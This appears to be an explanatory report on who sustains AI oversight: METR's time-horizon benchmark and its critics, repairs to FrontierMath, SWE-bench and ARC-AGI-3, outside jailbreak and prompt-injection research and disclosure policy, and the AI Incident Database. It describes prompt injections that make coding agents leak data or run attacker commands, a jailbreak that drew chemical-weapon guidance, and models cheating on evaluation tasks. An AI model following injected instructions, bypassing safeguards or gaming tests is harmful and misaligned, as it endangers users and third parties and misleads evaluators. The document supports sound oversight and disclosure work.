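Other organizations can do this work, but they are not interchangeable with METR. Irregular, for example, specializes in cybersecurity, and SecureBio in biological risks. If SecureBio closed, a team of cybersecurity experts couldn't simply take over its tests.

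EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI for others, faces a different obstacle, the cost of test material. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that it had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments such as Russia's and North Korea's bid up the price. In some fields, a new evaluator would need expensive material as well as skilled staff.

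Staff also move between these organizations. METR began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes that Barnes had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. More recently, the three members of the Hugging Face investigation in August came from METR and Redwood. By November, METR listed Redwood's former representative among its own technical staff, so the same team would now come from METR alone.

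A move like this leaves the number of people who can investigate an AI company unchanged. It makes a count of organizations misleading, because METR may grow by hiring from Redwood, and a funder who pays one evaluator to expand may partly be paying it to recruit from another. The total grows only when someone enters the field or leaves an AI company to join an evaluator.

Movement between the groups also has advantages, because a researcher who has worked at two evaluators knows how both operate and could help one take over from the other in an emergency. Shared tools make that easier. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and the outside users include at least one government unit. If METR closed, another evaluator could keep running the software, but it would still have to find people who know which tests to run and persuade the companies to give them access.

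## Who writes and repairs the benchmarks?

A benchmark becomes an oversight tool when people outside the AI companies use its scores to judge what new models can do and how quickly they are improving. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, had to be updated before its next annual edition. The evidence included the growing length of the tasks that AI could complete and a rise in the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from about 10% to 25% in ten months.

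Policymakers can rely on such numbers only if someone maintains the benchmark. Some tasks turn out to have wrong answers. Others leak onto the internet, where models may learn the answers in training. Tasks also become too easy for newer models, as METR's did. Every important new model also requires another round of testing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known benchmark rates a model by its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

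P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The test tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do any job that takes a person two days.

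The measure has spread well beyond specialists. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which first appeared in The New York Times, described AI companies trying to outdo each other's time horizons, and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. Many other publishers of the numbers also depend on METR. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes its figures directly from METR's analysis. A reader who finds the same number on both websites might easily mistake it for two separate measurements.

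### What happened when models outgrew the tasks

METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model. Staff first set up access and try the model on a few practice tasks, to find out which tools it needs and fix any spurious failures. They then start about a thousand runs, which should take a day, but often the software breaks or a task needs repair. Several people then review the runs in which the model may have cheated. METR warns that it has limited capacity and may skip models, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

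The tasks themselves need just as much attention. In January, METR (2026) released a new version of the benchmark with 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

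In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to its note on modelling assumptions. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, so solving one more or one fewer changes a model's success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR's David Rein had already stressed, in a post that Lee quotes, that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

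The chart then went about six and a half months without an update. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found on 6 October that the last logged update was still the one from 8 May. METR released the next version on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published their tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. METR has thus repaired the series, but if horizons double every four months, as they recently seemed to, they would roughly triple during a gap that long.

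At that pace, a repair that made the longest tasks eight times as long would last only about a year. Longer tasks also require more human work. METR's testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, and the original benchmark had about three successful attempts per task. At those rates, a 16-hour task costs $2,400 to $4,800 before bonuses. A task that takes a month of full-time work would cost about ten times as much, and METR would have to wait a month for the result. METR can probably afford this, but it may find it harder to think of month-long tasks that have a clear answer, need no outside context and leave a model no easy way to cheat.

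### Do the hours mean anything?

The harshest criticism concerns how METR timed people on its tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which gave many of them a reason to work slowly. In a small comparison on METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks in the benchmark's largest component have public solutions that models could have seen in training. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about how close AI is to replacing knowledge workers.

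METR agrees that its times are probably too long for someone who knows the job. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. This reading is reasonable, but people leave it out when they repeat the headline number.

A constant error in the human times would leave the trend unchanged. If every task really took a fifth as long, every horizon would be a fifth as long and would still double at the same rate. But Witkin argues that the errors probably aren't constant. Experts might save a much larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the true trend would be slower than the one on the chart.

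*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this by recalculating the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, so METR's shortcuts don't all bias the comparison between humans and AI in the same direction.

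This is good evidence that the trend holds despite many of the problems with the human times, but it doesn't fully answer Witkin. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same on the chart.

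Other critics accept the measurements but doubt that we can learn much from them about real work. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar. On the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 95% reliability only on tasks of about 50 minutes or less. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. But Marcus is right that a reader who cares about dependable work should look at the 80% figure first.

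Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records of AI use inside companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the METR chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. However, Naam gets the longer figures by extrapolating from a different index of AI ability, because METR hadn't measured the newest models. His evidence is also consistent with fast progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that success on its two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

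OpenAI's records may well give a more realistic picture of AI research than METR's tasks do. But OpenAI collects the records, estimates how long each task would take a person and decides what to publish, and outsiders can't rerun the work. If company data replaced independent benchmarks, the public would have to trust the companies' numbers.

### Repairs at FrontierMath, ARC Prize and SWE-bench

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. OpenAI paid for much of it, and Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. This is awkward because the benchmark is also used to compare OpenAI with its rivals.

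In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. The corrected tier was useful for comparing the best models for about three months. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it and Epoch had declared it saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

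So many errors could go unrepaired for so long because mistakes in a hard benchmark are easiest to find when models can solve nearly all of it, and by then it is nearly used up. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of 100 problems. A model that can solve only 5 of the 100 will lose about half a point on average, and nobody will be surprised by its low score. A model that can solve all of them will lose ten points, and the ten problems it appears to fail will be the ones with wrong answers in the key.

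SWE-bench shows the same pattern. Models must fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. University researchers created it in 2023, and in 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that this selection was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

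A company that competes on a benchmark has an interest in which benchmarks people take seriously, but that isn't enough reason to dismiss OpenAI's audit. The problems and tests are public, so other people can check its examples. Epoch also rated SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" in September, though Epoch has a tie to OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath. The concern for anyone who relies on the benchmark is that a company with a stake in the scores did so much of the checking. OpenAI's staff had the time and computing power to go through the failures, and they had to do so anyway to understand their own models.

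ARC Prize, a nonprofit, maintains a series of puzzles that people find much easier than AI systems do. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar environments and makes it work out what to do. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, according to the nonprofit's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. It scored 99.9% with another setup that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory.

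Both results are real, and the higher one may be closer to what a customer could achieve with the right tools. But only the lower one allows a fair comparison with other companies' models. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and readers could see how much of that claim depended on the setup because ARC Prize had also run the standard test. This part of the work requires someone outside the company to decide what counts as the same test and insist on running it, but it doesn't require new puzzles.

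### When one developer runs the test

Some safety benchmarks have no organization supporting them. Sam Paech, an independent developer, created EQ-Bench, which began as a test of how well models understand emotions, and Spiral-Bench, which tests whether chatbots flatter users or encourage delusions. In Spiral-Bench, one AI model plays a suggestible user in a long conversation with the chatbot, and another scores the chatbot's replies.

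This design lets one person run a benchmark, because nobody has to hire human testers or read every conversation. But if a company withdraws the model that does the scoring, the developer has to choose another and score the old conversations again. Otherwise a chatbot might seem to have improved only because the new model gives higher scores for the same behavior.

Paech has published Spiral-Bench's code, so somebody else could probably run it within days, though it is less certain that people would accept the new scores. Two volunteers might choose different judges and publish different rankings, and users would have to decide which one continued the original. A benchmark like this has a truck factor of one, but its replacement time could be short if someone took over while the old judge was still available. If nobody took over for a year, the new results might not be comparable with the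 old ones.

### Who would notice a mistake?

Open code and data make some parts of a benchmark much easier to replace. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, so outsiders can recalculate its horizons without its help. ErnestScribbler had AI write nearly all the code for the reanalysis. If METR's statisticians left, other people could still find a mistake like the one METR corrected in March, and probably fix it.

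A broken task is harder to catch from outside. If the published results show that every model failed a task, the task may be very hard or its scoring may be wrong. To find out which, someone has to read the task and watch what the models did. METR keeps some tasks private, and for open models it uses only hosting services that retain no data from the tests. Publishing everything would let more people look for errors, but it would also let models learn the answers, which was one of Witkin's complaints about the tasks that are already public.

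A sensible compromise would be to give a second organization the private tasks and have it rerun a sample from time to time. This should be easier because METR switched in January from its own testing software to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. The second team would still need enough experience to recognize when a model had cheated or a tool had failed.

Writing the next set of tasks is probably the hardest part to hand over, and AI doesn't yet seem able to do it. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. These employees design evaluations themselves, so their standards may be unusually high or may favour their own approach. But if they found none of the designs useful, an evaluator that lost its task writers couldn't simply ask a model to take over.

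## Who finds flaws outside formal testing programmes?

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a released AI product without an invitation from the company. People who do this mostly find jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user bypasses a model's safeguards and gets help that the model should refuse, which mostly endangers other people. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user, who is usually the victim.

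Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace the Red, concentrates on prompt injection. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts he published in August 2025. Going by their titles, 27 of them cover a total of 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Most of these products are coding agents, which write and run programs for a developer. Some of the flaws could leak private data, and others let an attacker run commands on the developer's computer.

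Rehberger found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed, according to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025*. He reported them privately, and many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days. Others were less helpful. One of the project's aims is to draw attention to unresponsive vendors, according to its website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025).

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, explains such findings to a wider audience. Halfway through Rehberger's series, Willison summarized each post in one sentence in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). He called the problems "classic" and noted how common they still were almost three years after people began discussing them. His summary can help a programmer who is choosing a coding agent and won't read 29 technical posts, though a company doesn't need it to fix its product.

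In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, told xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). The company may have acted on his report without telling him, but he had no way to know.

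### From discovery to repair

Security researchers have an established way of handling flaws in ordinary software. They report a flaw privately, the company confirms and fixes it, and they publish their findings after the repair or an agreed delay, usually 90 days. The same process can work well for AI. Aurascape, a security firm, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and fixed it within two weeks, according to the firm's press release on The Answer Detroit, *Aurascape Aura Labs Identifies and Reports ChatGPT Agent Mode Vulnerability*.

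*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and about 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. Only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked a reporting channel.

Even a company with a reporting channel may not accept reports of jailbreaks. Companies accepted reports of prompt injection in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it, but accepted reports of jailbreaks in only 3 of 11. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That is reasonable when a user gets a chatbot to be rude, but much less so when the chatbot explains how to make a weapon.

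OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its bounty for safety flaws, announced in 2026. It accepts cases in which an attacker can reliably hijack someone else's agent. General jailbreaks don't qualify, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, but the company periodically runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks. Anthropic has a bounty for jailbreaks. Researchers must apply to join, and Anthropic decides the payments at its own discretion using an internal scale.

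Adam Gleave, Barton-Cooper's co-author, runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. The two object to the secrecy of these programs. Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons through the programs. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep dangerous outputs and full prompts secret, but want them to be free to describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw.

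Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model within days of its launch, reportedly because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic later opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in that model. It doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. People who report a flaw can also warn other companies about it, and can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

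Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than weapons jailbreaks because it faced more pressure over the cyber ones, not because those are more dangerous. The timing supports this inference. However, weapons instructions can remain dangerous after a company has fixed the model that produced them, which is a good reason for some extra secrecy. It doesn't justify hiding how many jailbreaks people have found or how long the repairs took.

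The companies also grade the reports they receive, and have a reason to play down serious failures. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale. According to Quartz (2026), it would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to a user's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it affects, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale could prevent some arguments about whether a flaw is serious, but the public still couldn't be sure that a company had graded its own failures fairly unless an outsider applied the scale.

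### Nobody seems to have counted the finders

There appears to be no good public count of how much of this work depends on a few people. Rehberger's 29 posts show that one person can cover 15 products, but they don't show what share of the known flaws he found. They also make his pace look faster than it was, because he published in one month flaws he had found and reported earlier.

Counting named credits in the CVE system, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, might miss much of Rehberger's work, because only two of his 29 titles include a CVE number. Company acknowledgements also have gaps. Piao and colleagues found ten companies with private bounty programs, which only invited researchers could see. A finding under a permanent non-disclosure agreement may never appear under anyone's name.

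Credits show who reported a flaw first, not whether someone else would have found it a week later. Companies could answer that by publishing how often different people independently report the same flaw. Those that pay only the first person to report a flaw already have to keep track of duplicates. Losing one researcher would matter little if most flaws were reported several times, but could leave flaws open for longer if most were reported only once.

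### Suspended accounts and anti-hacking law

People who test AI systems outside formal programmes often break a company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited much of the testing that reveals their flaws, including jailbreaks. A company could close the researcher's account or go to court in response.

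Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator reproduced other people's work. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. The group withheld most other details to protect the people involved, so it is hard to judge how common the problem was. They also noted that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But a researcher may need the same account for other work, so even a small chance of losing it is a deterrent.

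In October 2026 OpenAI notified a security researcher that it had disabled their account for "Cyber Abuse", according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. The researcher had written about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit the flaws. By 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the decision. It may have had a good reason, but other researchers can't tell from this case what to avoid.

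Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them for bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. It isn't clear how the first law applies to someone who merely types an unusual request into a chatbot. OpenAI has nevertheless argued, in its legal fight with The New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

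The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reports. Companies can still sue, and a company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors, which matters most for tests that could produce illegal images. The legal risk affects what people test as well as how many people do it. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers respond to the uncertainty by choosing milder problems, or by testing models such as Meta's Llama that they can run on their own computers.

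### Safe harbours and shared reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments to protect good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalize these researchers' accounts, and it would offer an appeal and reinstate anyone it had penalized unfairly. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The company would not have the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had both reserved for themselves.

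OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, but it left some doubt about which activities qualified. Piao and colleagues found that, by 2025, 67% of the 48 company policies that mentioned AI had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other 120. That is about 54 policies in total, or roughly one for every five of the 264 companies. Many of these clauses may protect only conventional security research.

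In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, offered its customers a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), adopters promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. Someone testing an agent that one company has built on another's model might therefore need protection from both.

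State laws have done less. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on frontier AI in seven American states, four of which had become law. None of the bills makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour. Connecticut comes closest to a safe harbour because its definition of a cyberattack covers only unauthorized access, which excludes authorized tests. A developer could still treat such a test as misuse and suspend the person doing it. Disclose.io also worries that duties to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will encourage developers to block legitimate security work, but presents this as an inference.

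Researchers protected by a safe harbour still need to know where to send their reports. A flaw in one model often affects others, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a 2025 proposal by Longpre and a large group of colleagues for a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports on and track what developers did about them.

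Their group has since built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing ways to report flaws and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The FLARE-AI tool requires answers to six questions, asks others where relevant, and produces a report that the researcher can send to several companies and databases. At its launch in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had advised on the design, but that does not commit them to act on the reports they receive.

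### Could other people take over?

Finding flaws outside formal testing programmes is arguably the easiest oversight function to replace. Researchers don't need a company's permission to start, and bounties give them a reason to. Jailbreaks also seem to be plentiful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers combining simple, public techniques found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models tested. If one person stopped looking, someone else would probably find another jailbreak soon.

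AI may also be making ordinary software flaws easier to find. Microsoft's monthly security update for July 2026 covered 622 vulnerabilities, compared with 57 to 172 a month over the previous year, according to YesWeHack, another bounty platform. These figures cover Microsoft's software in general, so they don't show that anyone can now find new kinds of flaw in AI agents.

Rehberger's series suggests that agents received too little scrutiny in 2025. Developers were already using these products, and every coding agent he reviewed had flaws. If many capable people had been testing the agents and pressing vendors to fix them, he would probably have found much less. But Willison's description of the flaws as "classic" weakens the argument that only a rare expert could have found them. Few people may have been willing to test one product after another, contact each vendor and publish the results.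 The testing also cost money. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin, a coding agent, according to the title of one post about it.

A newcomer may also have trouble getting a company's attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to contact people they knew at the companies to get their findings noticed. Gleave's contacts would be of little use to an unknown researcher who took over the work, so that researcher might find the next flaw quickly but wait much longer for a fix.

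Bounties replace more of the work of finding flaws than of publishing them. A hundred researchers bound by permanent non-disclosure agreements could help a company repair its model without the public learning that the safeguards had failed. Bounties also pay for flaws in one company's products, so they give researchers little reason to compare 15 products from different companies or to write about the vendors that didn't reply.

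## Who keeps the record of AI incidents?

An AI incident database records cases in which AI hurt someone, or nearly did, so that other companies can avoid the same mistake. Aviation became much safer partly because the industry studied its accidents. In late 2018, Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began collecting AI failures in a spreadsheet to help make AI safer in the same way. He had early help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and other groups. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recounts how the project became the AI Incident Database, with its own small nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative.

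Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article. An editor then has to decide whether the event counts as an incident, whether the database already includes it and how to label it.

### What counts as an incident

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The editors record what public sources allege and don't rule on whether it is true. Their main test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company's AI program exposes employees' data through an ordinary security flaw, the event doesn't count, because AI didn't cause the leak.

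An event counts as near harm only if luck prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that counts, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a safeguard worked as designed. A chatbot's false answer doesn't count either unless it has some consequence, such as someone relying on it.

When a security researcher shows that an AI product could leak data, the editors normally file the report as an "issue", meaning a danger that hasn't yet led to a harmful event. Most of the flaws in Rehberger's series would presumably count as issues. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this category two years after the database's public launch, because such reports had built up in the review queue.

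### One event, many reports

The database gives each event a number and attaches all the reports about it. McGregor explained in the project's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), that incidents had no titles because companies and nonprofits would struggle to agree on them. Editors now write a title and a description of about 500 characters, and have to decide whether to present what happened as fact or as an allegation.

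If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation months later, the regulator's notice belongs to the original incident. If another robotaxi of the same kind blocks another ambulance, that is a separate event. The editors may record it as a "variant" of the first if the system, causes and harm are similar enough.

Other cases are much harder to divide into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on the more than 750 incidents then in the database, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since the authorities took many of the children into foster care. The editors also had to decide whether to record a separate incident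 for each family, and they entered the whole scandal as one.

In another case, YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify a particular viewer who was harmed, but the editors included the case because of the possible damage to society.

The number of incidents therefore partly reflects the editors' choices. If a new editor split cases like the Dutch scandal by victim, the count would jump even if AI caused no more harm than before.

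Labels let users find similar incidents and look for trends. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) created a set of labels for types of harm, and another set describes a system's goals, methods and technical failures. In 2024 each set covered little more than a quarter of the incidents. CSET refined its definitions several times, but its annotators still disagreed about some cases. Paeth and colleagues attribute this partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

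### Two editors and 400,000 users

Both of the database's incident editors have other jobs. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, teaches English at Georgetown, according to the AI Incident Database's *About* page. McGregor, the executive director, is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and belongs to an OECD expert network. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Sean McGregor* profile, he is also co-founder and lead research engineer of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, leads a group at the benchmarking organization MLCommons and advises the MIT project.

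These posts probably bring the database useful contacts and ideas. But they also mean that several oversight projects compete for one person's time and all depend on him, much as they might all depend on the same funder.

The technical side of the database has had more help. In February 2024 the Responsible AI Collaborative announced a partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety research organization UL Research Institutes (AI Incident Database, *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future*, 2024). The database's website lists four of the institute's engineers, but parts of the page are old and the arrangement may have changed.

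The editors' workload seems to be growing. The database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton, and, judging by the incident numbers, 109 in the next three months. It then added 148 from May to July. Some of that increase came from deliberate searches like the one for Kosovo, so it doesn't show that AI did 36% more harm.

The data are free to download, so the existing record would probably survive even if the organization closed. A new editor would also have more guidance than before, because Atherton and McGregor published a much longer version of their guide on 1 October 2026, with rules for dates, titles and many recurring types of incident. But the rules are only defaults, and an inexperienced editor could make mistakes that are hard to fix. For example, an editor who combines two company entries can't undo the change through the ordinary interface.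 If the entries turn out to be for different companies, someone may have to recover the data from the underlying database.

### Who should pay for maintenance?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. In November alone, they downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. Hosting costs jumped the next month because the traffic had exceeded what the servers could handle for free. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) asked for donations and corporate sponsors to pay for hosting, new entries, software repairs and other work.

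McGregor doubted that philanthropy was well suited to maintaining a project, though he added, "please contact us if we are wrong!" He hoped to find lasting support in the governance, risk and compliance industry, which helps companies follow rules and avoid costly mistakes. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* had similarly described incident databases as dependent on volunteers and inconsistent donations. It summarizes a 2024 report co-written by Heather Frase, who is on the AI Incident Database's board, so the two views aren't entirely independent.

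McGregor's doubt seems reasonable for grants that pay for a particular project, since a database needs hosting and editing every year. But the sponsorship scheme began as a one-year trial, so it was no more lasting than many grants. Sponsors also have less reason to keep paying when most of what they need is free. Some companies clearly valued the database's audience but paid Google to reach it. McGregor notes that they were buying the advertisements that appeared when people searched Google for the database's address.

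Trustible, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, led the first group of sponsors. Its customers will be able to see the database's reports inside the software and get alerts about incidents involving the kinds of AI they use. Trustible has an interest in a long and alarming list of incidents, because fear of incidents is a reason to buy its product. Its customers might prefer a shorter, milder list if their own failures appeared in the database.

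Trustible (2026) promised not to help decide which incidents the database includes or how editors evaluate them. However, McGregor's appeal offered sponsors "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to data. Both promises can hold if the input concerns matters such as software features. But a sponsor could also influence what the database covers without changing any entries, for instance by asking for a new set of labels or a separate database for one type of incident.

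The published rules help because outsiders can compare an entry with the guide and complain if it looks wrong. It would help more if the person who looked for sponsors had no part in editing. The database can't easily separate these jobs because it has only two named editors, one of whom is also the executive director. There is no sign that a sponsor has changed an entry, but a larger organization could protect entries better by separating the jobs than by relying on a promise.

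### Which other records could take over?

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) identifies the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) as the two prominent, actively maintained databases. Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC in 2019. When beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative* described its spreadsheet, it had more than 1,000 entries, with details such as the country, the sector and the system's operator. AIAAIC is probably the closest substitute for the AI Incident Database, since it also accepts public submissions and has editors review them.

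The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is much larger than the AI Incident Database because software compiles it. AIM listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards with entries up to 14 September 2026, and about 18,935 with entries up to 10 November, an increase of roughly 23 a day. The AI Incident Database was adding fewer than two a day over the summer.

But many of the OECD's entries wouldn't qualify as incidents under the AI Incident Database's rules. They include a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts, both of which the monitor labels hazards. It labels a leak of Claude users' account data an incident, even though the security hole was in another company's software. Some labels also contradict the summaries beside them. The summary of one entry about cyberattacks in Hyderabad describes "significant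 financial fraud", but according to the explanation of the label, no actual harm has occurred.

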